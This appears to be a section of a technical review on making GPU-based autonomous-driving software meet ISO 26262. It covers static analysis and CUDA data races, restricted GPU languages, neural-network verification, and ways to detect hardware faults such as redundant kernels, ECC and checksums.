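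The fallback must also trigger rarely enough for the car to be usable, which depends on the tail latency. Suppose the program runs ten times a second and misses one deadline in 10,000. A watchdog that braked after every miss would stop the car about every 17 minutes of driving. The developer could make it brake only after two misses in a row. If misses were independent, it would then brake about once in 2,800 hours. But if a miss had an even chance of being followed by another, because the car was still at the same busy junction, it would brake about every 33 minutes.

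## Coding rules and static analysis for C++ and CUDA

A watchdog can catch a late result, but not a programming error that produces a wrong result on time. Engineers use coding rules and static analysis to prevent such errors. Both apply to source code, so they depend less on the chip than on the programming language and how much of the program the tool can analyze.

### What a tool can decide

Some rules are easy to check. A tool can find every `goto` statement and every function with too many parameters by reading the program once. These checks look at one function at a time, so the work grows only in proportion to the code. IEC 61508, the parent standard of ISO 26262, highly recommends a size limit for software modules at all four of its safety levels, according to a comparison by exida, a certification company. A very large program can meet such a limit if its programmers divide it into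 enough modules.

Determining what a program will do when it runs is harder. For example, no tool can determine for every program whether it ever divides by zero. If one could, an engineer could add a division by zero to the end of any program without divisions, and the tool's answer would show whether the original program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

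These proofs assume unlimited memory. A real controller has a finite number of states, so a tool could in principle check them all, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8,192 possible states.

Tool makers therefore have to accept missed errors, accept false alarms, or restrict the programs they analyse. Coding rules help with the last option. For instance, if only a loop's header may change its counter, a tool can usually read the loop's bound directly from the code.

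### Why false alarms multiply

A sound static analysis tool works with the set of values each variable could have. If a speed lies between 0 and 70 and the program divides by the speed plus 1, the divisor lies between 1 and 71, and the tool reports nothing. If the program divides by the speed itself, the tool raises an alarm. The alarm is false if another module has already excluded zero in a way the tool can't detect.

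Pointers make this more common. Suppose a program sets a variable `gap` to 5, writes 0 to wherever the pointer `p` points, and then divides by `gap`. Unless the tool can prove that `p` points somewhere else, it has to assume that `gap` may now be 0.

Callbacks make it hard for a static analysis tool to determine the order of events. In a program built on ROS, one callback might load a map and another might read it. The source code doesn't show which message will arrive first, so the tool has to allow for the map being read before it is loaded. A warning about this may be a false alarm or a real error that nobody has seen yet.

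The number of possible execution orders grows very quickly with threads. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such threads in about 5.6 trillion. A tool can avoid listing these orders by assuming that another thread may change a shared variable at any moment. This is safe, but it discards most of the information the tool has gathered. Even right after the code checks that `gap` is above zero, the tool has to assume that it may be zero again.

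False alarms take engineers time to dismiss. Suppose a tool raises one per 1,000 lines and each takes half an hour to dismiss. A controller with 50,000 lines then needs 25 hours of work, and a driving program with a million lines needs 500. If pointers, callbacks and threads triple the rate, the driving program needs 1,500 hours, and engineers must repeat some of that work with every update.

### A data race in a few lines of CUDA

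A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing in the program puts the accesses in order. In C++, a program with a data race has undefined behaviour, which means that the language places no limits on what it may do. The following kernel counts the lidar points within 10 metres of the car:

```
__global__ void count_near(const float* distance, int* count, int n) {
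    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n && distance[i] < 10.0f)
        *count = *count + 1;
}
```

Each thread handles one point. The index stays within the array, and every variable has a value if the host code has set up the inputs properly. A checker that follows one thread at a time finds nothing wrong, and the count would be right if the threads ran one after another.

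On a GPU, two threads can both read a count of 4, both add 1, and both write 5. If all 32 threads of a warp read the count before any of them writes, 32 nearby points raise it by only 1. A later step that ignores objects with fewer than 20 points would then ignore this object. The programmer can fix the error by replacing the last line with `atomicAdd(count, 1)`, which prevents other threads from changing the count during each addition.

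A tool that analyses how threads interact can find this race. A race needs only two threads, so the tool can take any two, i and j, and check whether they can access the same address. Here both write to `count`, so they can. If each thread wrote to `out[i]` instead, no two threads would write to the same address. GPUVerify, a research tool from Imperial College London and Microsoft, uses this method to check kernels for any number of threads. A write to `out[index[i]]` is harder for it to check, because it would have to establish that no value appears twice in `index`.

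Other tools look for races by simulating the program. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing and Detecting CUDA Program Bugs*, describe Simulee, which interprets the compiled code and records which thread accesses which memory. It detected 20 of the 27 synchronisation bugs they had studied and 26 previously unknown bugs, 10 of which the developers had confirmed. Simulee is useful for finding bugs, but it missed seven known ones, so a clean report doesn't prove that a kernel has no race.

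### Five rules that CUDA is said to break

Data races are one problem among several. In 2018, Trompouki and Kosmidis, in *Brook Auto*, argued that every program in CUDA or OpenCL, a similar system that works on several makers' chips, violates five rules of ISO 26262:

- **Restricted use of pointers.** Host code handles pointers to its own memory and to the GPU's. The programmer has to keep them apart and state the right size for every copy between the two.
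- **No dynamic memory allocation.** The host code requests GPU memory while the program runs, which makes the maximum hard to establish. A program that keeps forgetting to release memory can make the GPU unusable.
- **Static verification of program properties.** Neither language limits loop counts or stack depth, so some inputs may make a kernel crash or hang. If a kernel needs more resources than the GPU has, the software may split it into several GPU calls without telling the programmer.
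- **Resilience to faults.** An invalid memory access in a kernel or a copy often crashes the driver, and the whole system then needs a restart.
- **No fault propagation.** Such a restart also stops programs that did nothing wrong. A leak of pinned memory, which the operating system can't move out to disk, can likewise destabilise the whole computer.

Trompouki and Kosmidis conclude that neither language is usable at ASIL D. They also reject a MISRA-style subset of CUDA because they consider pointers and dynamic allocation indispensable to the language.

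The first three points are weaker than they look. The rule only restricts the use of pointers, and ordinary MISRA C code contains many of them. A CUDA program can allocate all its GPU memory once, at start-up, in sizes fixed in the source code, or declare GPU arrays of fixed size, so an engineer can calculate the total in advance. A team can also put limits on its own loops. ISO also accepts justified substitutes for its recommended methods.

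The last two points are more serious, because careful application code can't fix a driver that crashes. Bakita and Anderson later warned that one invalid access may crash every program using NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which suggests that the problem remains.

### What checkers find in driving software

Much of the code in the best-known open-source driving programs comes from outside the car industry. Tabani and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262*, measured how far Apollo, one of these programs, followed ISO 26262's recommendations on software design, implementation and testing. According to *From Leaderboard to Deployment*, they found significant gaps, especially in modules that use GPU deep-learning libraries, which were not designed for safety-critical use. Apollo has changed considerably since 2019. A departure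 from a guideline is not necessarily a bug, but the developer still has to fix or justify it.

In *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for security weaknesses, many of which are also ordinary programming errors. They examined 20 releases of Apollo, Autoware (another open-source driving program) and AirSim (a simulator) from 2018 to 2024. They used CodeQL, which turns source code into a database of its structure and data flows that engineers can search for suspicious patterns.

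Integer overflows made up 59.6 per cent of the findings, and improperly checked inputs 16.1 per cent. An integer overflow occurs when a result is too large for its variable. For example, a colour image of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, with three channels of four bytes each, takes about 99.5 million bytes. A signed 32-bit integer can hold the size in bytes of a buffer for 21 such images, but not 22.

The findings were concentrated in perception-related modules, and many persisted for more than six months, across several releases, which suggests that the projects' developers did not routinely act on such warnings. The percentages show which kinds of weakness CodeQL reported most, not how many errors the programs contain. Cheng and colleagues searched for weaknesses in C++, Python and JavaScript, so the results provide little evidence about the GPU kernels.

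Research code does worse, at least by simple measures. *From Leaderboard to Deployment* examined 178 repositories behind entries on two public leaderboards for 3D object detection, using Pylint, which looks for errors in Python code, and Bandit, which looks for security problems. Only 13 repositories, or 7.3 per cent, had no critical errors and no high-severity security issues. A repository's popularity on GitHub did not correlate significantly with its number of errors.

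In 69 repositories, Bandit found code that catches an error and then does nothing about it. This common pattern matters for safety because, if reading a lidar scan fails there, the program may continue with missing data and report that it is working normally.

These figures describe Python research code, not the software in production cars. Some of the "critical errors" may also be false alarms, because the study counts failed imports, which Pylint can report when a library is simply missing from the machine running the check. The paper's error counts are also inconsistent. Its mean of 55.7 errors per repository implies about 9,900 in total, but elsewhere it reports 1,612. The study is still good evidence that a leading model's published code can't be put in a car as is, though few car makers would claim that it can.

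### NVIDIA's rules for CUDA

NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Guidelines for Robust and Safety Critical Programming* (2023) keep CUDA but restrict how programmers use it, an approach that Trompouki and Kosmidis rejected. Version 3.0.1 covers only what differs from standard C++. For the rest, NVIDIA tells developers to add a general rule set, such as MISRA's or AUTOSAR's.

The guidelines consist of 27 general rules, 9 extra rules for safety-critical programs and 5 directives. Each rule is mandatory, required or advisory, much as in MISRA C, and a tool should be able to check it. The directives are suggestions, and NVIDIA advises against having tools enforce them.

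Under one mandatory rule, either all active threads in a block must call the barrier `__syncthreads()` or none may. The command makes each thread wait until the others in its block reach it, so if a branch causes some threads to skip it, the rest may wait forever.

Mandatory safety rules also ban CUDA callbacks, assembly code inside kernels, and kernels that launch other kernels. As a result, every launch appears in the host code, and an analyst doesn't have to follow calls from the CUDA software back into the program.

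Under another rule, programmers should check for an error after every kernel launch. A launch returns no value, and CUDA stores any launch error separately. Suppose a program mistakenly launches its pedestrian detector with zero threads and then launches another kernel correctly. The second launch overwrites the error from the first. The program then reads whatever the detector's output buffer already contained, perhaps the pedestrians from the previous frame. The rule is surprisingly only advisory, so a team can skip the check without a formal justification. NVIDIA expects projects to adapt the rule categories, however, so a car maker could make this one mandatory.

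The guidelines don't ban pointers or dynamic allocation, and some of NVIDIA's examples of good code allocate GPU memory at run time. The guidelines also have no general rule against data races, and the counting kernel above breaks none of the 36 rules.

In NVIDIA's array-reversal example, each of 64 threads copies one number into memory that the block shares, waits at a barrier, and then reads the number in the mirrored position. Omitting this one barrier would create a data race, because thread 0 could read number 63 before thread 63 had written it. The closest guideline is to give shared memory a value before reading it, but this is a directive, so tools are not supposed to enforce it. The 2023 edition of MISRA C includes a guideline against data races between threads, but it is also a directive and was written for threads on ordinary processor cores.

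Tools produce false alarms even for the rules they can check. One rule requires a program to list exactly which threads in a warp take part in a joint operation. In an example of good code, every second thread takes part and the list is correct, but NVIDIA comments that the code "generates a false positive". The checker presumably can't work out that the listed threads are the ones that reach the operation.

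Commercial tools have begun to support these guidelines. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that Qt's analysis tool Axivion can check CUDA code against them, along with MISRA and CERT rules. It also looks for unused code and for dependencies that could undermine freedom from interference. Using Axivion saves a team from writing its own checker, but its feature list doesn't show how many errors it misses.

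### Languages that leave out the risky parts

Trompouki and Kosmidis based their alternative, Brook Auto, on Brook, a language from Stanford University that preceded CUDA. Brook kernels have no pointers, recursion or `goto`. They store data in streams, which are arrays with a recorded size, so a copy can't run past the end. Brook Auto also requires a fixed size for every stream and an upper limit for every loop, and it limits inputs and outputs to the number the GPU supports. An engineer can therefore calculate memory use by adding up the sizes of the streams. For example, five images of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, at four bytes per pixel, take about 41.5 megabytes.

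Brook Auto produces code for OpenGL, a programming interface for graphics. The program stores its data as an image and tells the GPU to draw a rectangle. The GPU then runs the kernel once for each pixel of the output. The kernel can read any position in its inputs but write only to its own pixel. As long as the input and output are separate images, the threads of one kernel can't have data races with each other.

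However, some simple tasks then take more steps. The counting kernel would have to write a 1 or a 0 for each lidar point and then add neighbouring values in pairs until one total remains, which takes ten passes for 1,024 points.

Reads outside an array don't crash the GPU either. Trompouki and Kosmidis explain in *DO-178C Certification of General-Purpose GPU Software*, a 2021 review for aviation, that such a read returns the value at the nearest edge or wraps round to the other side. This protects other programs on the GPU, but it can also hide a mistake. For example, a lane detector that reads past the right edge of the image gets a plausible pixel value and keeps running.

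Trompouki and Kosmidis compared the speed of Brook Auto programs with that of ordinary CPU code on a board with a VideoCore IV, a small, low-power GPU. A matrix multiplication ran up to 11 times as fast on the GPU, and an image filter 2.5 times. A running sum, a sparse-matrix multiplication and two financial programs were slower on the GPU at every size tested.

The largest speed-up, 135 times, came from bitonic sort. But the processor also ran bitonic sort, which suits it so badly that larger inputs took several hours. A normal sorting routine would finish those inputs in well under a second.

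A matrix multiplication in Brook Auto also reached 50 to 90 per cent of the speed of a handwritten OpenGL version, with 70 lines of code instead of 1,500. None of these tests compares Brook Auto with CUDA or runs a neural network. On this GPU, an array could have at most 2,048 elements on each side, so a program would have to process an 8-megapixel camera image in pieces.

A large advantage of this approach is that suppliers already have certified drivers for it. Aircraft cockpits use GPUs to draw flight instruments, and according to the 2021 review, authorities have approved drivers for OpenGL SC, the safety-critical version of OpenGL, at aviation's highest assurance level. OpenGL SC 1.0.1 offers only a fixed set of operations. Version 2.0 lets programmers write their own kernels, but they have to compile them in advance. According to the same review, the approach also makes code harder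 for people to review, because they have to understand a calculation that a programmer has written as drawing operations.

In 2021, *Comparison of GPU Computing Methodologies for Safety-Critical Systems*, by Benito, Trompouki and colleagues, compared the two methods on an Airbus prototype that locates an object in a camera image, using an avionics GPU and a certified driver. Writing the calculation directly in OpenGL SC 2.0 took nine days and about 1,200 lines of code, while Brook Auto took two and a half days and about 160 lines. The results were identical to the last bit. The OpenGL version processed 4,500 frames a second and the Brook Auto version 2,500, though the display needed only 60. Brook Auto therefore works with certified software on a real task, but one much smaller than driving.

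Newer interfaces let programmers use more of the GPU's abilities. Khronos, the industry group behind OpenGL, published Vulkan SC in 2022. Vulkan SC programs compile their GPU code in advance and reserve their memory at the start. Since 2023, Khronos has also been working on SYCL SC, a safety-critical version of SYCL, an open standard for writing GPU programs in C++. But general-purpose kernels in Vulkan and SYCL can write to shared memory, so programmers again have to guard against races themselves.

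*Safety-Oriented GPU Programming via Language Restriction* (Rodriguez, Pedernales and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by the Spanish research centre Ikerlan and two partners in Barcelona that shows the drawbacks restrictions can have. The researchers started with a model in Simulink, a graphical design tool widely used in the car industry. They generated CUDA code from the model, translated it into SYCL, and used a program to rewrite the SYCL code to follow recommendations in ISO 26262. The rewritten code stores each pointer together with the size of its data, waits explicitly for kernels to finish, and no longer depends on helper code from the translation tool.

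They tested three ways of handling memory. With traditional allocation, the program copies data to the GPU and back. With zero-copy, the GPU reads the host's memory directly, and with unified memory, the system moves data as needed. The table shows the average time per step, as a multiple of the time for CUDA with the same memory method:

| Memory method | Desktop GPU, translated | Desktop GPU, restricted | Jetson Orin, translated | Jetson Orin, restricted |
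|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 1.19 | 2.06 | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Zero-copy | 1.17 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.94 |
| Unified | 1.22 | 2.04 | 1.45 | 1.83 |

On the Jetson Orin, the restrictions alone made the translated code 22 to 53 per cent slower. Together, the translation and the restrictions would lengthen a 20-millisecond step to 33 to 39 milliseconds, about the time between frames from a camera running at 30 frames per second. Part of the slowdown may come from immature tools, since the compiler for the Orin only partly supported SYCL's memory features. Rodriguez and colleagues call the workflow promising for the stage before certification, but state that it is not a complete ISO 26262 process. The measurements cover a single application and give averages, not upper bounds.

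### Beyond the team's own code

OpenGL's one-pixel rule prevents races inside a kernel, and tools like GPUVerify can rule them out in many CUDA kernels. Some engineers are therefore only partly right when they object that coding rules control a program's syntax but not its concurrency. They also object that the rules don't control its drivers or closed-source libraries.

Races between the host code and the GPU are harder to exclude, because the host code may overwrite a camera image while a kernel is still reading it. A programmer can make the host wait for each kernel to finish, as the rewritten SYCL code does, but this can reduce throughput, as Lesage and colleagues' GPU lock did.

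The objection is right about drivers. The aviation review covers only application code and assumes the GPU's compiler has already been accepted. That assumption is reasonable for a cockpit display with a certified OpenGL SC driver. A car maker that uses CUDA needs equivalent evidence from NVIDIA, such as a certificate for the operating system and its drivers, because checking the application cannot provide it.

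Closed-source libraries cause the most trouble. Programmers rarely write their own matrix multiplications, because NVIDIA's libraries contain very fast ones. A source-code checker can't analyze the code inside such a library, so it has to rely on the documentation or assume that a call may change anything reachable through the pointers passed to it. Alcon and colleagues had a similar problem when they suspected that Apollo's closed libraries were stalling their profiler but couldn't confirm it.

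Open-source code is easier to inspect, but that alone doesn't satisfy ISO 26262. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that the standard allows outside libraries only if their developers followed suitable safety standards, and that self-driving software often relies on open-source libraries whose developers did not. A car maker then has to collect the missing evidence itself, pay a supplier for a certified version, or write a replacement that will probably be slower.

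### Neural networks: checked code, unchecked weights

The code that runs a trained neural network is in some ways ideal for static analysis. The sizes of the network's layers don't change, so the code's loops have known limits and its memory use is constant. For most layers, the code only multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results, and replaces negative numbers with zero.

The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Two networks can have identical code, yet one may recognise pedestrians that the other misses. A checker would produce the same report for both. Tests that measure how much of the code has run, which ISO 26262 also recommends, have the same weakness, because a single photograph can run every line of a simple network.

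Car software has long kept some of its behaviour in data, such as the tables an engine controller uses to set how much fuel to inject. Each entry in such a table belongs to a particular engine speed and load, so an engineer can see whether it is sensible. But nobody can check the 2 billion parameters of a model like Alpamayo 2 Edge in this way.

A checker can at least examine how a program loads its weights. Bandit flagged 144 of the 178 repositories in *From Leaderboard to Deployment* for using a loading function that can run code hidden in the weights file. An attacker could use such a file to change what the perception software detects.

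Formal verification of neural networks analyzes the weights themselves. The simplest method calculates the range of each neuron's output from the ranges of its inputs. Suppose a tiny network takes the brightness of two pixels, a and b, and reports a pedestrian if 3a − b is above 0.5. If a and b can each be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the lowest possible value of 3a − b is 3 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.6. This one calculation shows that the network reports a pedestrian for all of the infinitely many images in that range.

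In a deep network, these ranges grow wider with each layer because the method ignores how the neurons' values are related, which again causes false alarms. More exact tools treat each neuron's active and inactive states as separate cases. With 300 neurons, there can be up to 2^300 combinations, although good tools rule out most of them early.

In 2017, the tool Reluplex proved properties of networks of that size from ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. By 2022, entrants in VNN-COMP, an annual competition, could prove some properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. A typical proof of this kind shows that changes below a certain size, such as a slight shift in brightness, don't alter the network's answer for one image.

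Such a proof doesn't show that the original answer was right, and it doesn't cover the next image. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers could state in numbers what the network should do. Nobody has defined in terms of pixel values which images contain a pedestrian, and without that definition a tool can't prove that a network finds them all.

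## Detecting hardware faults in GPUs

A chip sometimes carries out its instructions incorrectly, even when the program and the network's weights have passed every check. A stray particle, a worn transistor or a manufacturing flaw can change a pedestrian detector's score from 0.9 to 0.1. Texas Instruments (2020) points out that all electronics eventually fail, so engineers can't eliminate these random faults and have to detect them and limit the harm. Brake and steering controllers do this with a second copy of each processor core. Duplicating a GPU costs far more, so researchers have looked for other ways to get the same protection.

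### How a chip produces a wrong answer

A transient fault lasts a moment and leaves no damage. Neutrons produced by cosmic rays, for example, can flip a bit in memory or cause a brief current spike in a logic circuit. A permanent fault, such as a broken connection, can corrupt every calculation that uses the affected circuit. Permanent faults come from ageing and from manufacturing defects that factory tests missed.

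Many faults do no harm, because the program never uses the corrupted value. Others crash the program or trigger an error detector, which at least makes the failure visible. The most dangerous outcome is silent data corruption, in which the program finishes with a wrong result and nothing on the chip reports an error.

Data from Google's servers suggest that defective chips cause more silent data corruption than the industry expected. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 5,000 chips per million are defective despite passing the manufacturer's tests, compared with the 100 to 500 the industry expects. They estimate that about 1,000 per million silently corrupt data, with estimates for individual computing platforms from 318 to 1,857. In tests of processors already known to be defective, the median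 rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every 1,200 hours.

These are data-centre chips. Car chips usually go through stricter testing, so the defect rates may not carry over.

### Failure rates and coverage

ISO 26262 asks developers to show that random hardware failures will rarely violate a safety goal. One way is to calculate the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures, which is the expected rate of such violations, usually given in FIT (failures per billion hours). Two further metrics describe how well the design copes with faults. The single-point fault metric is the share of the safety-related failure rate that can't violate a safety goal directly, because the faults are harmless or a safety mechanism controls them. The latent fault metric covers faults that stay hidden until a second one makes them dangerous, such as a comparison circuit that always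 reports a match. Texas Instruments lists these targets:

| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% | at most 100 FIT |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% | at most 100 FIT |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% | at most 10 FIT |

The failure rates in the last column, 10 and 100 FIT, are best read as recommended targets. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, from In Compliance Magazine, marks them as required for ASIL C and D and recommended for B, but describes the figures themselves as targets that the standard proposes. Infineon notes that the 2018 edition also offers an alternative to the probabilistic metric.

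The target applies to all the hardware behind a safety goal combined. In an example from *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, a control unit accounts for 3 FIT. At ASIL D, where the target is 10 FIT, that would leave 7 FIT for the rest of the hardware.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous faults that a safety mechanism detects or controls. For example, if a GPU has 1,000 FIT of dangerous faults, 99 per cent coverage leaves 10 FIT, and 90 per cent coverage leaves 100 FIT.

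One million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, total 0.4 billion hours of driving a year. At 10 FIT, about four of the cars would have such a failure each year. At 100 FIT, about 40 would, and with no detection, about 400 would.

If one car in a thousand had a chip as bad as the typical faulty processor in Google's tests, every 1,000 cars would produce about 330 wrong outputs a year. Many would be harmless, but the errors would recur in the same cars, which a fleet-wide average would not show.

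### Lockstep on a core and on a GPU

Lockstep is still the dominant safety mechanism for ASIL D, according to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*. Only the cores need duplicates, because error-correcting codes can protect memory and buses with much less silicon.

Lockstep can't detect a design error that both cores share, and a mismatch doesn't show which core is wrong. A conventional controller can respond to a mismatch by restarting or leaving the driver in charge, but a driverless car has to keep steering, so it needs either time to repeat the calculation or a third copy of it to outvote the faulty one.

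Lockstep also wastes capacity. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) notes that software can't use the second core separately, even for tasks that don't need protection. This is acceptable for a small core. But if a GPU draws 60 watts, for example, a lockstep partner would draw another 60 without processing any more camera frames. Two GPUs would also be hard to keep in step, because the order in which a GPU runs its threads depends partly on when data arrives from memory.

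A second GPU doubles the hardware cost, according to *Software-only Diverse Redundancy on GPUs for Autonomous Driving Platforms* (2019), by Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and two Spanish universities. Pairing the GPU with a different kind of accelerator instead nearly doubles the cost of design and verification, because engineers have to build and check the same function twice. The researchers therefore tried to run both copies of a computation on one GPU.

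### When both copies make the same mistake

Running a calculation twice exposes a fault only if the two results differ, and a common-cause fault can make both wrong in the same way. For example, if the supply voltage dips for a few nanoseconds while two cores multiply the same pair of numbers, the same circuit path in each core may be too slow, so both return the same wrong product.

Many lockstep microcontrollers run one core slightly behind the other, so a voltage dip disturbs different steps of the program in each core and probably causes different errors.

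A delay between the two copies doesn't alone protect against permanent faults. If both copies use the same broken multiplier, they may get the same wrong answer however long the delay. Diverse redundancy on a GPU therefore requires the copies to use different circuits at different times. ISO 26262 doesn't explain how to measure whether two copies are diverse enough, so safety experts usually have to judge.

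### Scheduling redundant kernels in hardware

A GPU contains many identical streaming multiprocessors, so it has the spare circuits to run a second copy of a computation. But its scheduler doesn't guarantee that the copies of a thread block will run on different multiprocessors. In *High-Integrity GPU Designs for Critical Real-Time Automotive Systems*, Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues proposed a small change to the scheduler that would guarantee this.

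In their design, a lockstep processor core reserves GPU memory for both copies of a kernel, supplies the input, launches the copies and compares the results. The GPU schedules them under one of two policies:

- **SRRS** (start, round-robin and serial) waits until the GPU is idle and then assigns the first copy's blocks to the multiprocessors in a fixed rotation. When that copy has finished, the second starts from a different multiprocessor. On a GPU with six, if the copies start at numbers 1 and 4, the fifth block runs on number 5 in one copy and number 2 in the other. No other kernel may run until both copies have finished.
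- **HALF** gives each copy half of the multiprocessors and runs them side by side. The processor core launches one copy slightly after the other, so the same calculation happens at different times.

Engineers would choose the policy for each kernel before the car goes on the road. SRRS suits kernels that are very short or fill the GPU, and HALF suits those that leave room for a second copy.

Alcaide and colleagues tested both policies in GPGPU-Sim, a GPU simulator, with six multiprocessors and 11 programs from Rodinia, a general benchmark suite. The baseline was the time taken to run two copies under the simulator's ordinary scheduler. HALF added almost no time for nine programs and at most 10 per cent for the other two. SRRS added up to 99 per cent, because it made copies that could have overlapped wait for each other. These overheads are in addition to the extra time needed to run every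 kernel twice.

They also ran the benchmarks on a real GPU, a GeForce GTX 1050 Ti, with the copies running one after the other. For all but two programs, the total time was almost the same as for a single copy. However, most of these programs spend only a small part of their time in GPU kernels. If a driving program kept the GPU busy for 60 per cent of the time between camera frames, running two copies in sequence would take 120 per cent of that time.

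The argument that this design can reach ASIL D depends on several conditions:

- The GPU must already meet ASIL B.
- Error-detecting or error-correcting codes must protect its memory and data connections.
- Lockstep cores must launch the kernels and compare the results.
- The car must have time to repeat a calculation after a mismatch, before the fault becomes dangerous.
- The kernel scheduler, which has no duplicate, needs regular tests. A scheduler fault that put both copies on the same multiprocessor would do no harm by itself, but could hide a later fault in that multiprocessor.

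The GTX 1050 Ti test measured only the time overhead of SRRS, because CUDA did not let the researchers choose which multiprocessors a kernel used. Bakita and Anderson's libsmctrl library now makes this possible on NVIDIA GPUs, so someone could test HALF on a real chip. However, the library relies on an undocumented feature, which makes it hard to justify in an ASIL D argument. In a later summary, *Reliability considerations in the use of high-performance processors in safety-critical systems*, Alcaide hoped to implement the group's ideas in real hardware through the European Processor Initiative.

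### Redundancy through software alone

The software-only method works on unmodified GPUs. The program launches two copies of each kernel in separate CUDA streams, and a lockstep core compares the results. Alcaide and colleagues treat three kinds of kernel differently:

- **Friendly kernels** leave enough room for both copies to run at once, so they need no further changes.
- **Short kernels** finish before the second copy starts, so both copies might use the same circuits. The program runs these on the lockstep processor instead.
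- **Heavy kernels** use more than half of some GPU resource, so the second copy has to wait. Programmers split or rearrange the work until two copies fit side by side.

The tests again used Rodinia on a GTX 1050 Ti, which has the same GPU architecture as NVIDIA's Drive PX2 car computer. In 100 runs of one program, the second copy started 9 to 18 microseconds after the first.

Running two copies of a friendly kernel together took less than twice as long as running one, although transferring and comparing large results slowed some programs further. One short kernel took seven times as long on the processor, which is tolerable for work that lasts only microseconds.

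Redundancy slowed heavy kernels much more. A nearest-neighbour search took 32.5 times as long, partly because the doubled data no longer fitted in the cache. Rearranging the search so that the copies could overlap slowed it by about another 2.5 times, to roughly 80 times its original run time. The large matrix multiplications in a driving network often fill a GPU, so they may well be heavy kernels too.

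The claim to ASIL D is weaker for an ordinary GPU than for the modified one, and Alcaide and colleagues limit it to "controlled scenarios". They assume that the initial delay between the copies lasts throughout the run, but an ordinary GPU doesn't guarantee this. They also concede that industrial users can't assess parts such as the kernel scheduler, because the documentation isn't detailed enough.

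Their argument that the copies use different circuits is also doubtful. It assumes that a multiprocessor runs threads from only one stream at a time, but the group's paper on the modified GPU gives an example of two kernels sharing a multiprocessor. If two streams can share one, running the copies in separate streams doesn't guarantee that they use different circuits.

A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so rounding can make two correct results differ slightly. A fault check that compares the two results has to tolerate such differences, so it also misses small errors.

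The group later extended the software method to three copies and developed a version for ordinary processor cores. In that version, a monitor uses the chip's performance counters to track both copies and pauses the trailing copy if it gets too close to the leading one. *Envisioning a Safety Island* lists hardware tools for the same purpose, including SafeDM, which measures how much execution differs between two cores, and SafeDE, which keeps a delay between them. Unlike lockstep cores, these cores can do separate work when a task doesn't need protection.

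### Cheaper checks

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. A common scheme adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. This takes far less memory than storing a second copy of the data, but it doesn't protect the arithmetic units or the schedulers.

In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) used neutron beams to expose two NVIDIA data-centre GPUs to the equivalent of more than 380,000 years of natural radiation. On the older GPU, a Tesla K40, error-correcting codes (ECC) reduced silent errors by only 14 to 22 per cent in three image networks.

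ECC did not reduce critical errors, those that changed what a network detected. For YOLOv1, an object detector, 8 per cent of silent errors were critical without ECC and 61 per cent were critical with it. Since silent errors fell by 21 per cent, critical errors would have become about six times as frequent. ECC is unlikely to have caused so large an increase, and chance may explain part of it if there were few critical errors. The safer conclusion is that ECC mainly removed errors the network would have tolerated anyway.

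ECC also made crashes and other visible failures up to 30 per cent more frequent, because it stops the program when it finds two flipped bits, which it can't correct. For a driverless car, a visible failure is better than a silent one, provided a fallback is ready.

Periodic self-tests run known inputs through the chip's circuits and compare the results with stored answers. They can find permanent faults but not a bit flip that has already passed. If the car runs the test only at start-up, a defect that develops during a drive can corrupt results until the next start. Tests can also miss defects that are already present. On one of Google's server platforms, tests before deployment found 12 per cent of the machines that turned out to be defective, and later tests found another 29 per cent. Google caught the rest through crashes, other suspicious events and checks inside its applications.

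Checksums can protect matrix multiplication, which Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found accounts for 70 to 86 per cent of the operations in the networks they tested. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), so its columns add up to 62 and 72. The program can calculate these totals another way, by adding up the columns of A, which gives (4, 6), and multiplying the result by B:

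4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

If a fault turns the 50 into 58, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, and the program detects the error. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, and the check adds a million, or 0.1 per cent. The slowdown can be larger than that, because the check also needs additions and may have to read the data again. *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (2020) applies this kind of check to convolutions, the filter operations in image networks.

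Checksum comparisons must also allow for rounding error. They miss a fault that sets both the product and the check value to zero, because the totals then match.

Plausibility checks flag values that make no sense, such as an infinite distance. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the logic gates of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU while it ran 63 small arithmetic programs. Of about 600 million corrupted values, only 1 per cent were infinite or "not a number", the code for an undefined result. About 51 per cent were zero, and the other 48 per cent were wrong but valid numbers.

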